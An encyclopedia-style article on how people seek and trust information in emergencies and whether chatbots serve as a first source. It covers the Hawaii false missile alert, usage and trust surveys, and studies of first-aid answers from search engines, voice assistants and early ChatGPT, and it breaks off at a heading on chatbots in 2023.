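# Conversational AI as a first source of information in emergencies

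## How people look for, check and trust information in an emergency

Conversational AI is software that answers questions in ordinary language. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, which writes its replies with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text. People began using chatbots for homework, recipes and office work, and some now also ask them what to do when a river is rising or a parent may be having a stroke. These people consult a chatbot before any other source when they suspect an emergency.

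How well a chatbot serves people in an emergency depends partly on the chatbot and partly on much older habits of finding and judging information. Crisis informatics is the study of how people produce, seek, share and judge information in emergencies, especially through digital technology. The field is young, but it builds on decades of work by sociologists who asked survivors of floods, hurricanes and tornadoes what they had heard, whom they had believed and when they had left. These researchers found that people who receive a warning seldom act on it at once.

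### What people do after a warning

People nearly always delay between receiving an alert and acting on it. *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a National Academies review of American research going back to the 1970s, identifies three activities that take up this time. People gather their families, and households with children or pets are slow to leave until everyone is together. They also pack, fill the car and secure the house. Finally, they look for confirmation and advice, which researchers call milling. Milling occurs regardless of the hazard, who sends the warning or what technology carries it, and the National Academies attribute it to basic human nature.

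People now do much of their searching and checking on a screen. *Evolutionary Characteristics and Influencing Factors of Public Response Behaviors*, a study of social media comments about Typhoon Ragasa in China, found users asking when the storm would make landfall, how strong the wind would be and whether work would stop. Others replied with advice, such as leaving low-lying ground. In the focus groups behind *Testing the public's response to receiving severe flood warnings*, participants read simulated phone alerts and described what they would do. Four answers made up 92 per cent of the actions they named: preparing to evacuate, judging whether the message was true and how great the risk was, contacting other people, and clicking the link. In the evacuation studies that Focus on Floods summarises, half the public first heard the warning informally from people they knew, and few left immediately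 unless the threat was imminent.

In *A Walk in the Park?*, an experiment set in a virtual city, participants' intention to look for more information rose when they felt anxious, but not when an app sent them a weather warning. This conflicts with the field research but hardly overturns it, because the participants were in no real danger. It does suggest that anxiety can lead people to look for information with or without an official message.

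### The Protective Action Decision Model

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) summarises this research in a flow chart that runs from the first sign of danger to the response. The chart starts with environmental cues, such as a funnel cloud; social cues, such as neighbours packing their cars; and warnings, which a source sends through a channel to a receiver.

People have to receive information, pay attention to it and understand it, and any of these steps can fail. When a tornado approached Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast the warning, and the residents who listened to Spanish-language stations missed it. Many people don't understand words like "hypocenter" and "millirem" even when they hear them clearly.

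The information people take in shapes their perceptions of the threat, the available actions and what Lindell and Perry call stakeholders, who include authorities, scientists, news media, employers and other households. People judge how likely the threat is and how it would affect them, their family, their home and their work. They judge whether each action would help and how much money, time, skill and effort it would take. They also judge how expert and trustworthy each stakeholder is, and whether it is responsible for protecting them.

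After forming these perceptions, the person works through five questions. The right-hand column of the table gives invented examples for someone who smells smoke.

| Stage | What the person has to settle | What they might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is the threat real? | Is there a wildfire near me? |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Could it reach my street? |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | Can I stay indoors, or do people usually leave? |
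| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | Is the coast road safer than the highway? |
| Protective action implementation | Must I do it now? | Can I wait until my daughter gets home? |

People who cannot settle one of these questions, but think they have time, stop to search for information. They work out what they need to know, then where and how to get it, then whether they need it right away. They might turn to a chatbot at the second step. Lindell and Perry described fewer options there, because telephone circuits jam in disasters and emergency agencies are too busy to take calls, so people rely on the mass media and each other. A chatbot replies in seconds as long as the internet connection works. Its answer is a new message that takes the person back to the start of the chart, where they must notice, understand and weigh it.

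How much harm a wrong answer does depends greatly on the stage at which someone asks. A person who asks which road to take may be sent the wrong way but is still alert to the fire, whereas a mistaken "no" to someone asking whether there is a fire at all stops the whole process of responding. People are also inclined to accept that "no", since research that Lindell and Perry cite shows that they try to keep seeing their surroundings as normal despite evidence to the contrary.

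Confirming a warning makes people more likely to comply with it, but it also delays them. If the message is ambiguous, they can keep searching and thinking until it is too late to get out. This is the best argument for asking a chatbot in an emergency, because a fast and correct answer would shorten the most dangerous part of the delay.

Lindell and Perry say that few people go through every step in order, and that a sufficiently credible or powerful source can get people to act without going through any of them. They also say it is still not entirely clear what motivates people to protect themselves, and in some studies perceived risk was unrelated to the precautions people took. They are more confident that panic is rare and that inappropriate responses to disaster come more often from inadequate information than from faulty thinking. If they are right, the quality of people's sources deserves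 at least as much attention as their state of mind.

### What makes a warning credible and usable

The National Academies list five things a warning should contain to prompt timely and suitable action: who is sending it, what the hazard is and what it can do, where it will strike, how much time people have, and exactly what they should do. *What it Takes to Get Passed On*, a study of messages after the Boston Marathon bombing, reports that warning specialists have concluded from broader evidence that nothing motivates appropriate public action more strongly than the content and style of the official message.

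The list fits the decision model closely. People can use the hazard and place to decide whether the threat is real and concerns them, the guidance to identify their options, and the time to decide whether they can wait. They have to look elsewhere for anything the message omits. Lindell and Perry give the example of notices to boil drinking water, which often don't explain whether people should also boil water for ice, brushing teeth, rinsing vegetables or washing dishes.

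Longer messages help for the same reason. US regulators have raised the limit on phone alerts from 90 characters to 360. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2018) found that longer messages made people less inclined to search for confirmation than shorter ones did. The study measured what people intended to do, which is weaker evidence than observing their behavior. Linking to the details may not be a substitute for including them in the message. Some research that the National Academies cite found that people under stress read only a few words of an alert and were unlikely to open linked content, although clicking the link was among the most common intentions in the flood focus groups.

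The National Academies recommend that messages use plain words, give specific places and times, and stay consistent from one to the next. They quote advice to state facts "authoritatively, confidently, and with certainty" even when some of the content is ambiguous. They also warn that people may dismiss a source once they suspect it is withholding information.

When official information comes late, most people do not intend to wait for it. In the survey behind *Municipal Risk Communication and Public Trust*, only 25.5 per cent of respondents thought it likely that they would wait for further instructions from the local authority before acting, if these might take several hours. For forest fires the figure was 14 per cent. Most respondents (72.5 per cent) would seek more information from the emergency services, and 10.3 per cent expected to spread updated but unfounded information, though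 people are presumably reluctant to admit this.

Rumours spread while people wait for official information. After the wildfires of 2023 on the Hawaiian island of Maui, which killed more than 100 people, thousands of social media users shared claims that the government had lit the fires with an energy weapon, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026). Delays by officials do not fully explain such rumours, since accounts linked to China were among those spreading stories of a secret weapon. Another rumour, that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the US disaster agency, would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, had more practical consequences for survivors.

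### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8.07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, during a drill, an employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a real alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state. It warned of an inbound ballistic missile, told people to "seek immediate shelter" and said this was not a drill. The agency retracted it through the same channels 38 minutes later. A real missile would have struck within twelve to fifteen minutes. Of the five items above, the alert included the hazard, the place and an instruction, but not the sender or the time of impact. It also did not explain what counts as shelter from a missile.

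In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (2019), Murthy, Krishna and their colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied what people wrote on Twitter that morning. They found 127,125 posts containing terms such as "ballistic", "shelter" and "alarm". They removed 69,151 retweets and 43,444 quote tweets, which left 14,530 original posts, 5,880 from the 38 minutes before the retraction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. They read these posts and grouped them by theme.

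Posts written while the alert was in effect had four themes: people tried to take in the news, passed it on, expressed fear, and tried to establish whether it was true. One user asked whether the threat was real, and another asked where the news coverage was. After the retraction, people kept sharing information and emotion, and three new themes appeared: anger at the agency, mistrust of future alerts, and complaints that nobody had known how to take shelter. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that coders can misread the tone of a tweet. Their search terms also did not limit the posts to people in Hawaii, so some reactions may have come from onlookers elsewhere. The study is good evidence that people tried to check the alert, but because it doesn't include a count for each theme, it is poor evidence of how common checking was.

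In *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, a conference paper that was not peer reviewed, Gissing and Avci (2018) coded media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning. To check the alert, 26 people turned to social media, 16 searched websites, 16 listened for sirens, 15 contacted other people, 11 watched television and three called the authorities. Gissing and Avci estimate that 64 may not have tried to check at all. They count 136 people as having taken protective action, but this figure is generous because it includes calls and texts to express emotion. Forty-three people tried to shelter in the building they were in, 18 did not know what to do, and four did nothing because they had heard no siren and concluded that the warning was false.

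DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, surveyed volunteers recruited through social media and email. Most respondents did not take shelter immediately and spent the time looking for more information, according to *Don't panic*, an account of the study by the University of Georgia, the lead author's university. The two samples are biased in different ways. Reporters tend to pick people with a story to tell, and a survey that recruits through social media will find people who use social media. Both samples still include a large group who looked for a second source when, as far as they knew, a missile was minutes away.

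People who checked a second source that morning could learn that they were safe while those who relied on phone alerts alone still believed a missile was coming. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Researchers surveying public on social media use during false missile alert* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, who represented Hawaii in Congress, had tweeted by 8.19 that the alert was a false alarm. Sixteen per cent of DeYoung's respondents had seen and shared the tweet. State officials also posted a correction on social media about 13 minutes after the alert, but the follow-up message to phones took another 25 minutes. Among those in Gissing and Avci's sample who mentioned how they had learned the truth, 21 named social media and 12 the official text.

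Panic was less common than the headlines implied. Jennifer Trivedi of the University of Delaware, who began interviewing people in Hawaii two days after the false alert, heard mostly about confusion and lack of information, and almost nobody used the word "panic". In Gissing and Avci's study, though, 21 of 207 people described themselves as panicked. The fear could also last. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine analysed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people in Hawaii (*Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*). People who had shown the least anxiety beforehand took the longest to settle, about 41 hours. The middle group took 23 hours, and the most anxious settled almost at once (Medical Xpress, 2019).

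The causes were ordinary. The alert went out around a shift change, and the employee who sent it believed the attack was real. The agency did not require a second person to approve a missile alert, and its exercise plans had no procedure for an all-clear.

### False alarms and later compliance

Emergency managers have long worried that people who live through enough false alarms will ignore a real one, but the evidence for this is mixed.

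Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether casualties in the United States varied with the local proportion of tornado warnings that prove false. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the recent proportion was higher. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes this finding in its discussion of Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80 per cent of warnings had been false. A regression of this kind shows where people died, but not whether they had heard the warning and ignored it.

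A controlled experiment gets closer to the mechanism but is less realistic. Participants used overnight temperature forecasts to decide whether to salt against ice, and some also had advice from a decision aid. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that participants trusted the warnings less and were less likely to follow the advice when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms (68 per cent) than when 29 of 45 were (64 per cent). Both the effect and the difference in false-alarm rates were moderate.

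*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) summarises two surveys with mixed findings on false alarms. Trainor and colleagues found that people disagree widely about what counts as a false alarm. The actual proportion of false alarms in a county did not predict how many its residents thought they had experienced, but it did predict how they responded to warnings. Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and concluded that fears of a cry-wolf effect may be exaggerated. DeYoung takes a similar view of the wider research, in which false alarms generally do not lead people to disregard later alerts. Harlow reported for Hawaii Public Radio that a majority in DeYoung's own survey were more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile alert, which suggests that a false alarm mainly reduces trust in warnings about the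 same hazard.

Most likely, one false alarm does limited harm, but a long run of them gradually reduces compliance, perhaps without people noticing. The sender's response afterwards also matters. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends openness, arguing that it reduces scepticism and strengthens trust in both the message and its source.

### Search engines and social media

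In 2012, Lindell and Perry still listed the internet as one channel among many, after sirens and telephones. Search engines made the internet easier to use in a hurry. A person can type a question, get a ranked list of pages labelled by publisher, and compare the weather service's result with the local paper's before opening either.

Social media added other people as a source of information. *Engage and Mobilize! Understanding Evolving Patterns of Social Media Usage* (Purohit, Buntain and colleagues, 2025) traces crisis informatics to a 2007 paper in which Leysia Palen and Sophia Liu foresaw, without using the term "social media", that communication technology would help the public improvise in disasters. Public expectations rose quickly. In a 2010 survey for the American Red Cross, 80 per cent of the general population and 69 per cent of the online population expected emergency agencies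 to monitor social media sites regularly so they could respond promptly.

Purohit and colleagues surveyed about 150 emergency professionals in the United States and Europe in 2022, interviewed 11, and concluded that social media had become an ordinary part of emergency agencies' work. Local agencies valued it highly for learning how bad a disaster was and for correcting errors in public. The main difficulties were still telling true posts from false ones and working out where a post came from, but the public's spread across more platforms had added another.

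### How a chatbot produces an answer

The large language model inside a chatbot consists of billions of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts them repeatedly to make the model better at predicting the next fragment of text in books, websites and other documents. Further training, on examples and ratings of good replies, makes the model answer questions. The developer then stops changing the numbers and releases the model. When a user asks a question, the model calculates which fragment is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. It does not look anything up unless the developer has given it a way to do so. The replies are often true, because training makes true sentences more likely, but the same process also produces false ones that read just as smoothly.

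Fixing a model's numbers also means its knowledge goes out of date. Training data end on some date, usually months before the model's public release, and better prediction cannot supply the name of a fire that started this afternoon. This matters little for advice that changes slowly, such as how to press on a bleeding wound, but it is critical for evacuation orders.

Developers deal with the problem through retrieval, in which the system around the model fetches current documents or data and gives them to the model before it answers. Fadurudeen's own weather assistant, Stormwise, is a simple example. It converts the user's location into coordinates, gets current conditions from one service and any active alerts from the US National Weather Service, and passes the results to a Claude model, which writes the guidance. General chatbots more often search the web and give the model passages from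 the pages they find.

Retrieval improves an answer only as far as the retrieved material allows. The system may not search at all, or it may find an outdated page or a rumour. It may also pass too little information to the model. Stormwise, for example, gave its model each alert's name, severity, urgency, area and headline, but not the full description or the official instructions. If an alert never reaches the model, no error message appears. Fadurudeen describes this as a silent absence because the model cannot tell that anything is missing. The user may then get false reassurance, which Fadurudeen set out to measure and which occurs when a chatbot says or implies that there is no danger while an official alert is active. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the chatbot signals danger when no official alert is active.

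### How an official alert reaches a phone

Official alerts are warnings from authorised public bodies. In the United States, most of them pass through one gateway run by FEMA. More than 1,800 federal, state, local, tribal and territorial authorities use it, according to FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) describes the gateway in detail.

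An official, such as a county emergency manager, writes the message in approved software and submits it. The gateway checks the sender's identity and confirms that the message follows the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format that lets different networks carry the same alert. It then sends the message simultaneously to radio and television stations, the government's weather radio network, state and local systems, an internet feed, and mobile carriers. Cell towers in the threatened area broadcast the alert to every compatible phone within range, so visitors get it as well as residents, and nobody has to sign up. FEMA says the broadcast works even when the network is too congested for calls and texts. The system still has gaps, because carriers take part voluntarily and users can switch off everything except a presidential alert.

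A chatbot does not receive emergency alerts automatically. A phone may sound an alarm while the chatbot open on it has no record of the warning, because the cell tower sent the alert to the phone and not to the chatbot's servers. The provider, meaning the company or agency that offers the chatbot to the public, has to fetch the alert. Internet services can read FEMA's feed once they have signed an agreement with the agency, and the National Weather Service publishes its active alerts through an open interface. A chatbot connected to an official feed can still repeat a false alert. In Hawaii, a chatbot that relied only on the official feed would have kept confirming the missile until somebody withdrew the alert.

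### What sets a chatbot apart from earlier sources

A chatbot answers the question a person asked. A county's boil-water notice can't cover every household use of water, but a chatbot can answer a parent's questions about ice, toothbrushes and baby bottles, in Spanish if the parent prefers. It can do this for thousands of people at once, even when the emergency services have stopped taking calls. This benefits people whom official warnings serve badly, provided the answers are right.

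A chatbot also gives a single, well-written answer. The National Academies recommend clear, specific, confident prose for official warnings because people act on it, but an agency is supposed to check its facts before writing that way. A chatbot writes that way by default, whether it has a live alert or only last year's training data, and the prose gives readers little indication of which it used.

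Chatbots also make sources less visible. People who mill in the usual way contact a different source through a different channel, which is a useful check because the second source might disagree. A page of search results at least shows several publishers side by side, although Google now often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above them. A chatbot compares the sources itself and gives the result. It may cite them, but the reader has to open them to learn whether they agree. If someone asks it to confirm a rumour, it may repeat the same rumour from a web page in more polished English.

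An exchange with a chatbot is also private, so neighbours and officials do not see a false answer and cannot correct it. DeYoung describes milling as partly seeing what other people are doing. In Hawaii, people who saw the correction in a tweet told their neighbours, and officials could read the rumours on Twitter that morning and post a denial beneath them.

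## How many people ask a chatbot first

The more people turn to a chatbot in an emergency, the more these differences matter. Evidence on who asks a chatbot first is thin, but it suggests that few people do so in fires, floods and earthquakes, and that the habit may be more common with medical problems. General surveys make the number easy to overestimate. About half of American adults use chatbots, about a third have asked AI about their health in the past year, and about one in ten gets news from chatbots at least sometimes, but someone who does all of these may still not think of asking a chatbot during a flood.

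### General use

The most reliable American figures come from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses and interviews some members by telephone, so the survey also reaches people who are rarely online. Pew asked respondents whether they "ever use" an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". Forty-nine per cent said yes, and 24 per cent said they use one at least once a day.

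In August 2024, 33 per cent told Pew that they had used a chatbot at least once. The comparison probably understates the growth, because the older question counted people who had tried ChatGPT once and given up, and the newer one may not.

Pew found that 42 per cent of adults use chatbots to search for information, the most common of the uses it asked all chatbot users about. Even more, 60 per cent, read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10 per cent are not sure whether they do.

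Surveys of online volunteers produce much higher figures. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 92.7 per cent had used a chatbot at least once. They cite an Ipsos study for the BBC that put the figure at 58 per cent. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research, and warn that its members are probably more familiar with AI than the general population.

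### Health questions

KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March about where they had sought health information or advice in the past year. Thirty-two per cent had asked an AI tool or chatbot, 68 per cent had used a search engine and 80 per cent had asked a health professional. In Pew's survey, taken a week earlier, 20 per cent of adults used chatbots for "medical advice". The gap is probably due to KFF's question also covering information, since people may not think of looking up a condition as seeking advice.

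In the KFF poll, 41 per cent of those who had asked AI about health said a major reason was that they wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. They turned to a chatbot before a doctor, but they may have used a search engine before either, since the poll doesn't show which source people tried first. Sixteen per cent of all adults had used AI to help them decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. This was the closest KFF came to asking about emergencies, but the figure covers minor problems such as sore knees as well as urgent ones such as chest pain.

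In an older survey, from June 2024, Julie Ayre and her colleagues at the University of Sydney asked a representative sample of more than 2,000 Australian adults whether they had used ChatGPT to answer health questions. They reported in InSight+, a medical magazine, that 9.9 per cent had done so in the first half of that year. Of these people, 37 per cent had asked what symptoms meant and 36 per cent had asked what action to take. That means fewer than 4 per cent of all adults had asked each of these questions, although use has probably grown a good deal since. Of those who had not asked ChatGPT about health, 39 per cent said they would consider doing so within six months.

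Some people accept a chatbot's answer instead of consulting a health professional. King's Health Partners (2026), a partnership of London hospitals and King's College London, polled 2,093 UK adults between 24 and 30 March. Fifteen per cent had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another part of the National Health Service (NHS). Among those who had sought health advice from AI, 21 per cent had decided against seeing a professional because of something in a chatbot's reply, and 20 per cent said the chatbot had not encouraged them to get a professional opinion.

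The poll did not establish who needed care, so these figures do not show how many people came to harm. The 21 per cent may include both people who rightly skipped an appointment and people who should have gone to hospital. The most common reasons for asking a chatbot were convenience (46 per cent) and curiosity (45 per cent), but 39 per cent had been unsure whether their problem was serious enough for a GP, and 25 per cent had been waiting too long for NHS services. A wrong answer does the most damage when people are unsure whether a problem is serious.

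### News

Most people learn about wildfires and floods from the news, and few get news from chatbots. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 adults between 18 and 24 August 2025 for *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. Two per cent got news from chatbots often, 7 per cent sometimes, 16 per cent rarely and 75 per cent never. Fewer than 1 per cent preferred chatbots to other sources of news.

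In the February 2026 survey, 13 per cent of adults said they used chatbots to get news. This does not necessarily mean that use rose from the earlier 9 per cent, because the questions differed. In August, respondents could choose "rarely", and 25 per cent got news from chatbots at least that often. In February they had to answer yes or no, so occasional users had to decide for themselves whether they counted.

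Among people who get news from chatbots, a third find it hard to tell what is true, 24 per cent find it easy and 42 per cent are not sure. About half at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. These doubts could help in a disaster if they led people to check with the weather service or the county, but Pew did not ask what people do when they suspect a mistake.

### Trust in chatbots and other sources

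Enock and Margetts asked respondents how much they trusted the accuracy of six sources: chatbots, experts, friends and family, online search, newspapers and television, and social media. Each person rated every source on a four-point scale, from "not at all" to "very much", for two topics picked at random from six.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust chatbots very much |
|---|---|---|
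| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

On most topics, people trusted chatbots less than they did experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers and television and much more than social media. The exception was climate change, where chatbots ranked above friends and family.

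The ranking is more informative than the percentages, which are probably too high for the population as a whole. People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them that everyone else had, depending on the topic, and a Prolific sample contains too many weekly users. KFF found the same divide in the United States, where 69 per cent of those who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 18 per cent of those who had not. Weighting the two groups by size implies that about a third of all US adults trusted it, half the British figure for health.

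Neither survey covered emergencies, and trust may be a poor predictor of what people do in one. Enock and Margetts suggest, but did not test, that people may choose a source that is easy to reach and trusted enough over a better one that is hard to reach. This idea fits the conditions of an emergency. It is also consistent with KFF's finding that 65 per cent of those who had asked AI about health named quick or immediate information as a major reason.

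### Who uses chatbots most

Age makes the largest difference to chatbot use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on Pew's February survey, reports that 57 per cent of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use any chatbot. Among people of all ages who don't use chatbots, about two-thirds think they are unlikely to use one in the next year, and 60 per cent give lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of privacy (54 per cent) and distrust of the information (45 per cent).

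Among people with similar habits of use, however, Enock and Margetts found that older people were more likely to trust chatbots about health, law and elections, with the odds 12 to 14 per cent higher for each additional decade of age.

In Ayre's survey, people were more likely to ask ChatGPT about health if they had low health literacy, came from a non-English-speaking country or spoke another language at home. The last two groups were also more likely to ask questions that a clinician would normally answer, such as what a symptom means. Like the Spanish-speaking residents of Saragosa, they may have trouble with official information in English. But Ayre and her colleagues caution that chatbots are generally less accurate in other languages.

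The effect of access to care is less clear. In KFF's poll, 30 per cent of uninsured adults had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14 per cent of insured adults, but insurance made no difference to whether people asked about physical health. Access seems to affect people's reasons for asking more than whether they ask. Among those who had used AI for health, 38 per cent of under-30s gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6 per cent of people aged 50 and over. Of those with household incomes below $40,000, 32 per cent said they could not afford to see a provider.

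### What people consult in disasters

Japan provides the clearest contrast between everyday use and disaster use. The communications ministry's *Information and Communications in Japan* (2026) reports that the share of people who had used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, rose from 26.7 to 58.8 per cent in a year. The latest figure comes from an online survey of 1,236 people in January and February 2026. Part of the rise comes from including 15- to 19-year-olds for the first time. Among adults aged 20 and over, the figure was 52.2 per cent.

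Even so, teenagers expect to turn to television or radio news in a disaster. The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, questioned 4,700 people aged 16 to 19 online between 21 and 29 July for its *Awareness Survey of 18-Year-Olds* (2026). It asked where they expected to get local disaster and evacuation information, and let them choose up to three sources. Television and radio news came first, at 55 to 66 per cent depending on the type of area. The social network X followed at 35 to 44 per cent, then municipal websites and emails, then the messaging app LINE.

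The survey did not list chatbots as an option. Respondents could choose "other sources", but fewer than 4 per cent did so in any type of area. People tend to overlook an "other" box, but more of these teenagers would probably have ticked it if many had thought of a chatbot as their main source. Faced with an evacuation order on a night of heavy rain, between 34 and 44 per cent said they would check their surroundings and the latest information before deciding, which is a form of milling.

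Adults in Japan have similar preferences. *Television Regarded in Japan as the Most Reliable Real-Time Information Source* describes a July 2025 online survey of 3,000 people aged 20 to 79 by the research company Cross Marketing. Television was by far the most popular source immediately after a disaster, and younger people leaned towards social media.

People may not do what they expect to do, so surveys taken after real events are better evidence. On 9 December 2025, the day after an earthquake off Aomori in northern Japan, the authorities issued an advisory that another large earthquake might follow. The city of Iwaki then surveyed 2,604 residents online. According to the city's *Citizen Survey on the Follow-up Earthquake Advisory* (2026), about 70 per cent had learned of the advisory from television or government channels. Younger residents relied more on social media and older ones on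 newspapers. The city publicised the survey through its own social media accounts and neighbourhood circulars, so the survey probably overrepresented people who already follow official announcements.

Evidence from specific American disasters is patchier. *Dependencies under pressure*, a study of 1,030 Florida residents directly affected by Hurricane Ian, found that almost every demographic group relied strongly on traditional media brands. Ian struck in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT launched, so the study is only a baseline. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) asked roughly 30 residents of Los Angeles County where they got information about wildfires. Eighty per cent named social media, 76.7 per cent news media and 43.3 per cent government wildfire websites. Each resident accounts for about three percentage points, and the question was not about what they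 had done during a fire.

In *Did you use AI during the L.A. wildfires?*, Matt Pearce, a Los Angeles journalist, asked residents through an online form how they had used AI before and during the fires of January 2025. The responses may include revealing stories, but they cannot show how common those experiences were, because anyone could fill in the form.

People use AI in disasters for more than asking what is happening. After an earthquake in Kumamoto, in south-western Japan, in July 2026, Misato Kaetsu fled with her family to an evacuation centre. She used generative AI on her phone to build an online information board for people affected by the quake. Jiji Press' *Generative AI Aiding Quake Relief in Kumamoto* (2026) also describes fake videos of the disaster, apparently made with AI, that spread on social media.

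### What the surveys imply for emergencies

Half of American adults do not use chatbots, and few of them seem likely to try one for the first time during an emergency. If people under stress fall back on familiar tools, the 24 per cent who use a chatbot every day are the most likely to ask it first. However, the Japanese teenagers are a reason to doubt that assumption.

People are probably more likely to ask a chatbot first in a medical emergency than in a public hazard. A wildfire or tsunami sets off phone alerts, sirens and broadcasts, so most people will hear of the danger that way and might then use a chatbot to check it. Someone who wakes at night with chest pain gets no alert and has to work out alone whether the pain is serious. The KFF and King's Health Partners polls show that a sizeable minority already take such questions to AI.

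Some people will also get an AI answer first without choosing to. A person who types "tsunami warning" into Google may see an AI Overview above the link to the weather service. A survey would record that person as using a search engine, so even a well-designed question about chatbots would understate how much the public relies on AI.

Surveys taken soon after a disaster would give better evidence if they asked which source people tried first and included chatbots among the answers. Providers could also count the questions about smoke, flooding or evacuation that come from areas under an active official alert. These counts would show how many people asked, but not what they had checked beforehand. Even a small share could be many people. If 1 per cent of the residents of an evacuation zone of 500,000 asked a chatbot first, that would be 5,000 people.

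## First-aid instructions from search engines, voice assistants and chatbots

Someone whose father has just collapsed needs instructions quickly. Chatbots should be better suited to answering first-aid questions than most other emergency questions, because first-aid advice changes slowly. Researchers can also check the answers against published guidelines.

Researchers look for several kinds of mistakes, some more serious than others. An answer may contain a factual error, such as the wrong depth for chest compressions, omit a step, or give the right steps in the wrong order. It may also describe the first aid correctly but fail to tell the user to call an ambulance first. That is usually the most serious mistake, because most first aid only keeps a person alive until someone arrives with drugs and equipment.

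### Google's answer boxes

Before Google put AI Overviews above its search results, it used that space for quotations from web pages. A "featured snippet" quotes the passage that seems to fit the query best, and a "People also ask" panel lists related questions that open to show similar quotations. Birkun and Gautam (2023), in *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, tested how well these features would help a bystander.

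Between 28 December 2022 and 9 January 2023, the researchers ran ten Google searches, pairing "what to do" and "how to help" with bleeding, chest pain, choking, not breathing and seizure. They collected up to eleven answer boxes per search because they thought nobody in an emergency would read more. Google produced 98, but two-thirds were of no use, mostly because they answered a different question. Removing duplicates left 27. The search "how to help not breathing" yielded none. The two researchers then separately marked the 27 answers against checklists they had drawn up from the 2020 first-aid guidelines of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, and settled their differences by discussion.

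Only three of the 27 answers (11.1 per cent) told the reader to contact the emergency services. All three gave the American number, 911, although the search region was set to the United Kingdom, where the number is 999. Of five answers on choking, one suggested encouraging the person to cough, and none said what to do if the person stopped responding. No answer about chest pain advised keeping the person at rest, and no answer about someone who was not breathing mentioned a defibrillator, the device that gives the heart an electric shock.

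Eighteen answers (66.7 per cent) contained advice that was either potentially harmful or unsuitable for an untrained person. Baking soda and hot drinks for chest pain are bad advice. A tourniquet for heavy bleeding is a real treatment, but the study classed it, like rescue breaths, as unsuitable for an untrained bystander. So the share of answers that were plainly wrong is presumably well below two-thirds.

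The web pages quoted in the boxes were better than the boxes themselves. Twenty-two of the 27 source pages gave an emergency number, though usually the American one. On bleeding, the source pages gave checklist instructions in full 47.6 per cent of the time on average, while the boxes stayed below 20 per cent on every topic. Birkun and Gautam say this happened because Google's software extracted only the passage that most resembled the query. If a page opened with "call an ambulance" and described chest compressions further down, the box might show only the compressions. A language model that summarises the whole page could in principle avoid this.

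### Voice assistants and the first ChatGPT

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) means pressing hard and fast on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped, sometimes with rescue breaths in between. It takes both hands, so a voice assistant would be more useful than a screen. But Birkun and Gautam cite an early study by Bickmore and colleagues in which Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri failed to answer health questions more than half the time, and recommended potentially harmful or fatal actions in about 30 per cent of cases.

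In *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* (2023), Murk, Goralnick and colleagues asked Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana eight questions about CPR aloud. They typed the same questions into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two emergency physicians rated the answers, but the paper does not name any guideline they used.

Nineteen of the assistants' 32 answers were related to CPR. The others included details of a film called *CPR* and a link to Colorado Public Radio, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Limitations to CPR Directions Given by Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*. Nine answers suggested calling the emergency services. Eleven gave instructions of some kind, but only four gave them aloud, and instructions shown only on a screen are little help to someone kneeling over a patient.

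ChatGPT did much better, with all eight of its answers relevant and six containing instructions. But the instructions lacked detail. Of the 17 answers from any product that explained how to do CPR, 71 per cent gave the hand position, 47 per cent the compression depth and 35 per cent the compression rate. Because most omitted the rate, a bystander following them could press too slowly to keep blood moving.

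### Chatbots in 2023

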